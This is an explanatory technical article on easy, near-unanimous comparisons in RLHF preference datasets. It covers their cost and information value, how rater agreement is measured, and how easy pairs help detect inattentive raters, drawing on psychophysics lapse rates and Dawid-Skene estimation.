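# Easy comparisons in preference datasets: what they are for and what they cost

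## How preference data is collected, and why easy comparisons look wasteful

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two AI responses to it and a record of which response a person preferred. Companies that build large language models use these datasets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the set of methods that helped turn programs that continue text into assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF is most useful for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a clear explanation, where people have to judge which response is better.

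Developers mostly ask people to compare responses because writing ideal ones is harder. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives this as the practical reason why preference data scales where written demonstrations do not. Comparing is also faster. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people took about 2.5 minutes to read a book passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary of it or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries.

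### Making a comparison

To make one comparison, a developer takes a prompt, generates two responses with one or more language models, and shows both to a rater (papers also say annotator, labeler or worker). The rater picks the better response and, in many interfaces, also grades how much better it is. Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (2023) had four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one, so the rater must pick a side.

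Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the few large human-labelled collections that anyone can download in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They took prompts from records of real chatbot conversations, had two of 17 language models answer each prompt, and sent every pair of answers to three to five raters. The raters compared the answers on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a reason in a sentence or two. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three ratings that lay closest together, and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The result was 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters.

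Some comparisons are much harder than others. In an invented example, the prompt is "My basil plant is drooping and the soil is dry. What should I do?" Response A reads, "Water it slowly until a little runs out of the bottom of the pot, then let it drain. Basil usually perks up within a few hours. If it doesn't, move it out of direct sun for a day." Response B reads, "Basil is a popular herb in Italian cooking. It goes well with tomatoes and mozzarella." Nearly everyone who reads both will pick A. An easy comparison is one that nearly all attentive raters, say 95% or more, answer the same way.

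A second pair has the same prompt and response A, but response B is now: "Give it a good soak, and empty the saucer after half an hour so the roots don't sit in water. It should recover by this evening. After that, check the soil with a finger every day or two." Some raters will prefer B for its advice about the saucer, and others will prefer A for its advice about the sun. Attentive raters would split close to evenly, so this pair is a near-tie. The prompt is the same in both cases, so how easy a comparison is depends on the pair of responses and not just on the prompt.

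Easy comparisons arise whenever a strong model and a weak one answer the same prompt. Using HelpSteer3 data, *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates that a response from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beats one from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion with a probability of about 0.98. The probability falls to 0.72 against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The 17 models used for *HelpSteer3-Preference* included one with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion, so some pairs were bound to be lopsided.

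### From choices to a trained model

One rater's opinion about basil is of little use by itself. The developer wants scores for responses that no rater has seen, and trains a reward model to supply them. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The difference between the scores of two responses is the reward gap. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns that gap into the probability p that a rater prefers the higher-scored response:

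p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the computer calculates p for the response the rater chose, then calculates the loss, −log(p). If the model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen response 2.2 higher, the loss falls to 0.11, and if it scores the rejected response 2.2 higher, the loss is 2.3. In practice, almost everyone reduces strength labels to "chosen" and "rejected" at this point, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject.

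The reward model then replaces the raters. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for responses like those the raters judged.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper showed that the reward can be recovered from the best possible language model that training with a reward model could produce. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, a response's reward equals a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the trained model's probability of giving the response divided by the starting model's. The prompt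 term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the scaled log-ratios can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Both routes use the same formula for a rater's choice, so the arithmetic below is relevant to both.

### The case against easy comparisons

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the 2026 price at roughly $1 or more per prompt, sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by an AI model. A fairly small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. Anyone paying this much will care about query efficiency, which is how much they learn about response quality per comparison.

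Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which expresses how much one answer is expected to narrow the estimate of an unknown quantity, here the reward gap. The answer is 1 if the rater picks the favoured response, which happens with probability p, and 0 if not. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimate of the gap shifts in proportion to how surprising the answer is, measured as the answer minus p. The Fisher information is the average of the square of that difference, which is p(1−p).

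At an even split, each answer is off by 0.5, so the average square is 0.25. When 99% of raters agree, 99 answers in 100 are off by 0.01 and the other is off by 0.99, so the average square is just under 0.01. The table adds the cases in between. Its last column gives the number of answers needed to estimate the gap with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of 0.2, using the usual large-sample approximation.

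| Raters who pick the favoured response | Reward gap | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.05 | 526 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 2,525 |

So one answer to a near-tie adds as much precision as about 25 answers to a 99% pair. At a dollar per answer, $100 spent on near-ties gives the same precision as about $2,500 spent on 99% pairs.

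A gap of 4.6 does not need to be known as precisely as a gap near zero, but easy comparisons still look wasteful. A developer who only wants to know which response is better needs just a handful of answers, and most people could have guessed the result without any. Money spent on further answers is wasted. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare labeling an easy pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

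Recent training recipes act on this reasoning. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model that compares two responses in writing before it gives a verdict. The first round of training used 50,000 comparisons. The second round, which used reinforcement learning, used 5,000 that the model judged correctly in only two to six of eight attempts, which excluded pairs it got right every time. Pairs that are easy for the model will often, but not always, be easy for people. Other methods, such as the one in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), pick the response pairs automatically before anyone labels them.

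### Why the closest pair is not always the best

The 25-to-1 figure needs a correction because it describes the information one answer gives about the gap between two particular responses, which developers seldom care about. The reward model has to learn which features make a response good, so that it can score new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a review of the field for statisticians, gives the formula for when the reward is a weighted sum of features: the information from a comparison is p(1−p) multiplied by a term that grows with the square of the difference between the two responses' features.

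The second factor can change the ranking. In the simplest case, the reward is one unknown weight times one feature. Two responses with the same amount of the feature split raters evenly whatever the weight is, so the answer gives no information about it. The most informative pair has a reward gap of about 2.4, at which around 92% of raters give the same answer. A pair that 99% of raters answer the same way is nearly half as informative as that best pair, far more than one twenty-fifth.

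Real rewards depend on many features, so two very different responses can earn the same reward if their merits offset each other. One may be thorough but rambling, the other crisp but incomplete. Such pairs score well on both factors and are the kind to look for. Two nearly identical paragraphs about basil make a poor query even though raters split on them. Easy comparisons still tend to score lower under the fuller formula, because p(1−p) shrinks exponentially as the gap widens while the other factor grows only with the square of the gap. For moderately easy comparisons, though, the shortfall is much smaller than the table suggests.

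Dataset builders often discard the closest comparisons, even though p(1−p) is highest for them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic kept a comparison only if the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference. Wang and colleagues excluded pairs whose ratings averaged to a tie from their reward-model training.

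Human answers are noisy, most of all on close calls. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that, before any cleaning, raters' agreement on which response was better and by how much was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, but it points to a gap in the theory. When raters split evenly, p(1−p) is 0.25 whether the merits of the two responses balance or all the raters were guessing.

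The basic calculation holds only if the rater is attentive, the scale of the rewards is already known, and the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes how people choose. Easy comparisons matter where one of these conditions fails, but their value there has to be weighed against the labels they use up. Because the developer knows the right answer in advance, an easy comparison can expose a rater who is not reading, or one whose care or standards have changed over time. Easy comparisons can also help determine the scale of the learned reward and test whether a reward model gets obvious cases right, and in some settings they are useful as training data.

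## How to tell that nearly everyone agrees on a comparison

Whether a comparison is easy depends on how a large group of attentive raters would answer it, but developers often pay for only one answer. They have to infer how other raters would answer from repeated ratings of a sample of comparisons, or from indirect signs such as how strongly the one rater felt.

### Agreement in published datasets

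In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI experiment with RLHF, hired raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts. Two raters picked the same summary in 72% of comparisons, while chance would give 50%. OpenAI's researchers also judged some of the comparisons themselves. The least proficient raters agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same model. The most proficient raters agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, which were an early model's summary and a human-written one.

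OpenAI's next large study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), covered far more varied prompts, but agreement rates hardly changed. It introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3%. Anthropic's 63%, from the same year, is lower, but it measures how often raters agreed with researchers, not with each other.

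These rates also depend on the question raters are asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students re-rate 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Two students rated each pair, and they could answer that neither response was better. They gave the same answer 59% of the time, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer.

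### What an average hides

Two datasets can have the same rate of agreement between raters but different shares of easy pairs. Suppose two raters agree 75% of the time in both. In the first, half the pairs could be easy because everyone agrees on them, while the other half are coin flips, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. The second could have no easy pairs if every pair splits about 85 to 15, because two raters then agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², which is also about 75%.

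In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) picked out two comparisons from OpenAI's summarization data that 22 raters had answered. On two summaries of a post about a road trip, the raters split 11 to 11. On two summaries of a post about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same one, and the other summary had garbled what the writer's friends thought. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much the two responses differ in quality.

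With more than two raters per pair, the two explanations predict different patterns. The table shows what five raters would do under each explanation, next to the results from *DramaGrow* (2026), in which the same five people judged 96 pairs of AI-written drama.

| | All five agree | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half unanimous, half coin flips | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Every pair splits 85–15 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
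| *DramaGrow* | 56% | 21% | 22% |

The drama data look more like the mixture. Two of the five raters agreed 76–78% of the time on average, close to the 75% of the invented datasets, yet all five agreed on 54 of the 96 pairs. The fit is rough, partly because these raters could also answer "hard to distinguish".

OpenAI's summaries give a similar hint. Using the majority answer of three raters instead of a single rater's answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had had the same 72% chance of matching the researchers on every pair, the majority would have matched them 81% of the time. If the pairs had been a pure mixture of unanimous ones and coin flips, the majority would have matched them 72% of the time, the same as one rater. The actual figure of 77% is between these two.

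### How many pairs divide raters, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of split votes in chatbot data. The researchers obtained individual raters' answers for two datasets that had previously published only combined answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores.

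They counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different responses, unless every rater chose a tie or only a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The remaining 61% and 76% include ties and mild disagreements, so not all of them are easy comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26% of raters' individual answers in MultiPref, after removing very long texts.

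Three of the researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, two responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and unclear prompts to 20% and 22%. For example, when told to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database server, while the other began to act like one. Factual and other errors contributed to only 14% and 24%. These shares are approximate because the samples were small. But most of the splits look like differences of taste or interpretation, which more careful rating would not remove.

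Published agreement scores can hide such splits. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a later set of direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, had a raw agreement of 0.489 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. Keeping only the three closest annotators' answers to each comparison, and dropping the 10% of comparisons where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping the 22% with an average of zero brought it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues, who also kept the three closest answers, reported 0.890 for HelpSteer3.

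Suppose three of five raters answer that the first response in a pair is much better, and the other two answer that the second is much better. The rule keeps only the three majority answers, so the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous strong preference. Anyone searching such a dataset for easy comparisons needs the raters' answers from before the cleaning.

### Asking several raters

The direct method is to ask several people independently and keep the pairs on which they all agree, but small panels let many near-ties through. Suppose half the pairs in a pool get the same answer from 99% of raters and the other half are coin flips. Three raters will agree by luck on a quarter of the coin flips, so about one in five unanimous pairs will be a coin flip. With five raters, that share falls to about one in 16.

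To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of raters agree on one pair, a developer would need 59 unanimous answers. The 22–0 vote on the married man shows only that at least 87% would agree. Collecting 59 answers for every easy comparison would cost too much, but checking a whole set is much cheaper. The developer can show the shortlisted pairs to raters whose answers weren't used to choose them. If 2% of the new answers go against the expected ones, raters can be evenly split on at most 4% of the pairs.

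Requiring unanimity also discards good pairs, since some raters are careless. If every rater guesses on one comparison in ten, 5% of the answers to an easy pair will be wrong, and a panel of four will disagree on about 19% of easy pairs.

Raters should see the pairs in the format in which the developer will use them. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students also scored each response separately, and the pairs they strongly disagreed about were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the pair. With two raters per pair, though, chance alone would produce much of this mismatch, because two people who disagree about a near-tie today may well agree about it next week.

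AI models are cheaper raters than people, and some researchers keep only the pairs on which several models agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had four people check 50 pairs on which three AI judges agreed and 50 on which they split. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. The filter helps, but even unanimous AI judges disagreed with the human consensus more than a fifth of the time.

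### Strength labels and expert answers

If raters also grade the strength of their preference, the developer can roughly judge how easy each pair is without further labelling. A grade of "slightly better" is a good sign that a pair is not easy. In the repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only 17 of the 29 "slightly better" choices favoured the same response the second time.

A rating of "much better" is weaker evidence that other raters would agree. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater had a significant preference for the first response and at least one other had a significant preference for the second.

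Raters also use the scales differently. In HelpSteer3, the general, science and coding comparisons came from one vendor, whose raters mostly answered "better" in one direction or the other. The multilingual comparisons came from another, whose raters' answers clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts produced more similar responses. Either way, a fixed cut-off such as "keep every 'much better'" would select differently from the two groups. In 2020, OpenAI dealt with this by setting a separate cut-off for each rater on a nine-point confidence scale. Above that cut-off, the rater's answers matched the researchers' 80% of the time.

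An expert's answer can establish which response is correct, but it is poor evidence of how ordinary raters will vote. OpenAI's researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest summary pairs and 80% of the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion makes an answer more trustworthy, but a pair that needs discussion isn't easy for someone working alone. Discussion also may not settle every case. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed about AI responses because they worked from different professional frameworks.

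### Making one response worse

A developer can also create an easy comparison by deliberately making one response worse. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, replaced a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, which meets the 95% threshold for an easy comparison. With this method, the developer knows which response is better before any rater sees the pair.

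Raters have to be able to notice the damage, however. Changing a date in a history answer also produces a known winner, but raters who don't look up the date will have no basis for choosing. So the developer still needs to test a sample of the damaged pairs on people. Swapped responses also have the drawback of looking odd among ordinary comparisons, where both responses at least address the prompt.

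### Using a reward model's confidence

The cheapest method for a large dataset is to let an existing reward model pick. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, take the Bradley-Terry probability p that the first response wins and calculate

certainty = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A pair's certainty is 0 when a model scores the two responses equally and close to 1 when the gap between the scores is large. Researchers rank all the pairs by certainty and keep the top ones to use as hidden checks on paid raters.

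To test the ranking, they ran Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, on six preference datasets. On most datasets, for the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, its choice matched the dataset's label over 90% of the time. Its accuracy across all pairs was substantially lower. Two smaller reward models showed the same trend.

We have good reason to expect a trend like this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons agreed with raters more often as the difference between the two responses' rewards grew, almost exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

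But the 90% figure is weaker evidence of human agreement than it looks, because some of the labels are not human votes, although Liu and colleagues call all six datasets human preference data. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and counted the safe one as preferred. RewardBench includes mathematics and coding pairs in which only one answer is correct. Matching these labels shows that the model can recognise a safe response or a correct answer, but not how a group of raters would split.

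Even with human labels, a 90% match rate is still an average over many pairs. Suppose that, on the tenth of pairs where the model is most confident, its choice matches a randomly chosen rater 90% of the time. Raters could split 90–10 in favor of the model's choice on every one of those pairs, or they could all agree with it on four-fifths of them and split evenly on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward gap from the same Skywork model identifies pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They used MultiPref, where they could see all four raters' answers. They measured the probability that the model gives a smaller gap to a randomly chosen pair on which raters strongly disagreed than to a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed, so 0.5 is chance. Skywork scored 0.494. The researchers' own Bradley-Terry models did no better, even when trained on every rater's answer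 instead of the majority's.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) supports the same conclusion for persuasive arguments. Two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 58% of the time, whether an AI judge's scores for the arguments were close together or far apart.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues looked at the whole range of reward gaps, and the most extreme tenth may be different. A large gap also doesn't have to mean that raters are unanimous. A model can learn that longer answers usually win and score them far higher, even though a steady minority of raters prefers short ones. Reward confidence is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist comparisons, but people should check them before anyone treats them as easy.

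Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict the spread of opinion along with the average. The best of these scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but too low to replace a panel.

### Agreed is not the same as correct

Even if 99% of raters would pick the same response, they may all be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferring longer answers and preferring fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data. OpenAI's raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary, partly because the three sentences were about 50% longer and so covered more. Anthropic's researchers noticed that their raters often preferred responses with broken web links.

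The best evidence on confident wrong answers comes from Hosking and colleagues, who had language models answer prompts in either an assertive or a hesitant tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses. The crowdworkers underestimated the share of responses with factual errors by about 5 percentage points when the tone was hesitant and about 22 when it was assertive.

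When an assertive tone misleads most raters, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to choose the worse response. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking the better response, the majority of three will pick it 78% of the time. If an assertive tone cuts each rater's chance to 40%, the majority of three will pick it only 35% of the time, and a larger panel will pick it even less often.

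A wider panel of raters can help if the bias is particular to one group. Early datasets relied on few people. At one stage, about 20 US-based crowdworkers had produced some 80% of Anthropic's data. OpenAI tested how much the choice of raters matters by dividing its InstructGPT raters into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same team of contractors.

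Wider samples of raters show larger differences in judgement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI responses vary with the person and the context. Safety judgements in another dataset, DICES, differed systematically between demographic groups. Even if every rater in one country finds a response harmless, a panel from ten countries may disagree about it.

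AI judges are a narrow pool too. The three models tested in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with people about 70%. All three favoured whichever response came second, although the order was random. Adding more models of this kind would increase agreement for reasons unrelated to quality.

Selection by a reward model has the same weakness, because the model learned from raters and will be most confident where it has absorbed their habits. Anthropic tested its reward model on comparisons with agreed answers and found three where it confidently preferred a polished but misleading response to an honest admission of ignorance. The worst was about US presidential elections. One response said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation that put the number of electors at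 270, when there are 538. The researchers had written the bad response, and the model had been trained only on machine-written ones, which may be why it did so badly. If comparisons were ranked by the model's confidence, this pair would be near the top with the wrong response marked as better, and a rater who knew the facts would appear to have chosen wrongly.

So a developer should add a correctness check to any method based on votes, strength labels or reward gaps. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the reward model's shortlist. Experts are most useful when the answer depends on a fact they can look up. If the developer makes the worse response by deliberately damaging a sound one, the added flaw doesn't need a correctness check. To guard against the preference for length, the developer can make the better response the shorter one in half of the pairs, so that always choosing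 the longer response does no better than guessing.

The safest pairs are those with a flaw that is obvious from the text alone. A rater does not need to know anything about plants to see that a paragraph on Italian cooking will not help with a drooping basil plant.

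## What an easy comparison reveals about the rater

A rater's answer to an easy comparison mainly shows whether they were paying attention. Someone who picks the paragraph on Italian cooking almost certainly didn't read it, but we can't tell whether someone who picks the advice about the saucer thought hard or chose at random.

### A rater who sometimes guesses

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model inattention as occasional guessing. On each comparison, the rater either reads the responses and answers as an attentive person would, or picks one at random. Let t be the share of comparisons the rater attends to, so that the guessing rate is 1 − t. Let p be the share of attentive raters who favour the more popular response. The probability that this rater picks it is

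q = t × p + (1 − t) × 1/2 = 1/2 + t(p − 1/2)

A rater who guesses on one comparison in five has t = 0.8. On a pair that 99% of attentive raters answer the same way, this rater picks the favoured response 89% of the time, ten points less than someone who always pays attention. On a pair that splits attentive raters 60–40, the figure is 58%, only two points less. On an evenly split pair, it is 50% for any value of t.

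Fisher information puts a number on the difference. One answer carries 1/(q(1 − q)) units of information about q. Since q rises by p − 1/2 for each unit of t, converting this into information about t means multiplying by the square of p − 1/2:

information about t = (p − 1/2)² / (q(1 − q))

The table shows the results for a rater with t = 0.8. Its last column gives the number of answers needed to estimate t with a standard error of 0.1.

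| Attentive raters who pick the favoured response | This rater picks it | Information about t per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | 0.04 | 2,436 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.30 | 336 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.08 | 92 |
| 95% | 86% | 1.68 | 59 |
| 99% | 89% | 2.49 | 40 |

The order of the pairs is the reverse of that in the earlier table, which showed how much an answer to each pair reveals about the reward gap. The developer learns about 60 times as much about the rater's attention from one answer to a 99% pair as from one answer to a 60–40 pair, and learns nothing about it from a 50–50 pair. Liu and colleagues, in their work on golden questions, therefore look for pairs with near-certain answers.

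The formula holds only if the rater guesses equally often on every pair, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A rater who skims may still notice that a paragraph is about the wrong subject, but guess when both responses look sensible. Easy comparisons will then make the rater look more attentive than they are on the rest of the work. Easy comparisons also mostly miss raters who never guess but are bad at telling close responses apart.

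### Screening two raters

Suppose one rater guesses on 4% of comparisons and another on 40%, and that any attentive person would get the easy ones right. Half of guesses are right by luck, so the two raters get 98% and 80% of easy comparisons right. If the developer gives each of them 20 easy comparisons and requires 18 correct answers to pass, the careful rater passes about 99% of the time and the careless one about 21%. Someone who guessed on everything would pass about once in 5,000 attempts.

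Suppose the developer uses 60–40 pairs instead, and counts the more popular response as correct. The careful rater scores 59.6% on average and the careless one 56%. Separating them as well as the 20 easy comparisons did would take about 2,000 pairs, or about 1,100 if the developer is willing to fail 5% of careful raters instead of 1%. At a dollar per answer, testing each rater would cost about $1,100 to $2,000 instead of $20.

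Real preference datasets are a mixture, but many are closer to the second case. *How Humans Help LLMs* considers a developer who inspects a sample of a rater's answers to decide whether the rater is fully attentive or guesses on at least, say, a fifth of comparisons. The paper calculates the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, even one that used the exact share of people who prefer each response. Three datasets in which most preferences were vague required 100 to 500 inspected answers per rater to bring that error rate down to a reasonable level. A fourth, in which most preferences were clear, required far fewer.

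The counts are rough because some of the preference shares in this calculation came from reward models, which predict human disagreement poorly. Even so, if a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and an expert has to check several hundred of them, the company may as well pay the expert to do the labeling.

When questions have clear answers, a short test can be enough to choose whom to hire. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, simulated 31 workers labeling 1,000 two-choice items and gave each worker ten control questions with known answers. Their method used the scores to choose a team, always of fewer than ten workers, whose weighted vote was more accurate than that of larger teams made up of as many top scorers as the budget allowed. However, every item had one correct answer, and each worker was equally accurate on all items, so the result applies much better to easy comparisons than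 to near-ties.

### Lapses in psychophysics

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, dealt with inattentive people long before reward models existed. In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two displays contains a faint pattern. The researcher repeats this at several levels of contrast and fits a curve to the share of correct answers. The curve starts at 50%, where the pattern is invisible, and rises as the pattern gets clearer. Its threshold is the contrast the observer needs to reach a set level of performance, and its slope is how quickly performance improves with contrast.

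Observers sometimes blink or lose concentration, and then have to guess even when the pattern is obvious. The curve therefore levels off a little below 100%, and psychologists call the shortfall the lapse rate. Half of all guesses are right, so the lapse rate is half the guessing rate. If a person guesses on 20% of trials, their curve levels off at 90%, and their lapse rate is 10%.

Lapses are rare, but ignoring them can distort the fitted slope. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) gives an example with six blocks of 50 trials. The observer has answered the first 49 trials of the easiest block correctly, and the fitted slope is 1.045. On the last trial the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. This one answer out of 300 cuts the slope to 0.560 if the researcher assumes that lapses never happen. Letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6% instead gives a slope of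 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

The slope collapses because the fitting method penalises each answer by −log of its predicted probability, the same loss developers use to train reward models. A curve that is close to 100% at the easiest level gives a wrong answer there a probability near zero, so the penalty for one is very large. Without an allowance for lapses, the fit can reduce that penalty only by flattening the whole curve.

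In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, ignoring lapse rates of up to 5% made slope estimates as much as 30% too low. Collecting more data shrank the margin of error but not the bias, so a researcher would become more confident in a wrong estimate.

Lapses biased the threshold estimates most in experiments that included very easy trials, but leaving those trials out doesn't remove the bias. Lapses still distorted the estimates significantly when no trial was easy enough for a score above 80%. Without easy trials, the researcher also has almost no way of finding out how often the observer lapses.

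Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide for users of software that fits these curves, simulates 3,000 answers from an observer who never lapses, spread over five levels of difficulty. The observer gets only 85% right even at the easiest level. A curve with a lapse rate of zero fits these answers about as well as one with a lapse rate of 10%, so the researcher cannot tell someone who never guesses from someone who guesses a fifth of the time. The guide recommends using some of the trials as "free trials", which are so easy that a wrong answer is almost certainly a lapse.

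Middling comparisons have the same problem because, by the formula for q, they reveal only the product of t and p − 1/2. If a rater picks the favoured response 70% of the time, the rater may never guess on a pair that splits attentive raters 70–30, or may guess half the time on a pair that splits them 90–10. On a pair where p is known to be close to 1, only the rater's guessing can explain a low score.

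Letting the lapse rate vary does not replace the need for easy trials. Wichmann and Hill reported that it made the threshold and slope estimates essentially unbiased once there were enough trials. Prins tried to replicate this in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* and could not. Significant bias remained, especially when a computer chose each trial based on the earlier answers. Active selection of response pairs works similarly, so a developer who uses it to collect mostly near-ties should expect the same problem, unless the procedure also reserves some comparisons for measuring lapses.

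Some early RLHF researchers adopted the allowance for lapses but not the free trials. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of a computer agent's behaviour, and the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This assumption caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%, so a single careless answer can add at most about 3.0 to the loss, however large the reward gap. Without the cap, a careless answer to a pair with a reward gap of 10 adds 10. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the earlier paper doesn't explain where the 10% came from, and tests versions that estimate the share of random answers from the preference data. Estimating the share is an improvement if the data include enough lopsided pairs.

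### Inferring attention from agreement

A developer might object that nobody needs known answers, because careless raters will give themselves away by disagreeing with everyone else. Statisticians have had a method for this since 1979. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure the errors that different observers make in patient records when the true answer isn't available. Applied to comparisons, their method goes like this:

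1. Take the majority's choice on each comparison as the provisional answer.
2. Calculate how often each rater gave the provisional answer.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the full version, each provisional answer is a probability, so a 3–2 vote counts for less than a 5–0 vote when the raters are about equally good. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and can outvote five raters who are right 60% of the time, who get about 0.4 each.

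Agreement alone can be enough to work out how accurate each rater is. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method for doing this. Suppose raters A and B agree on 86% of comparisons, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 66%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1, so that chance agreement becomes zero, gives 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. If the raters make mistakes independently, each of these numbers is the product of two raters' reliabilities, where a reliability of 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A's reliability is then the square root of 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32, which is 0.9, so A is right 95% of the time. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) introduced this method and proved that, in the worst case, no other method can do fundamentally better.

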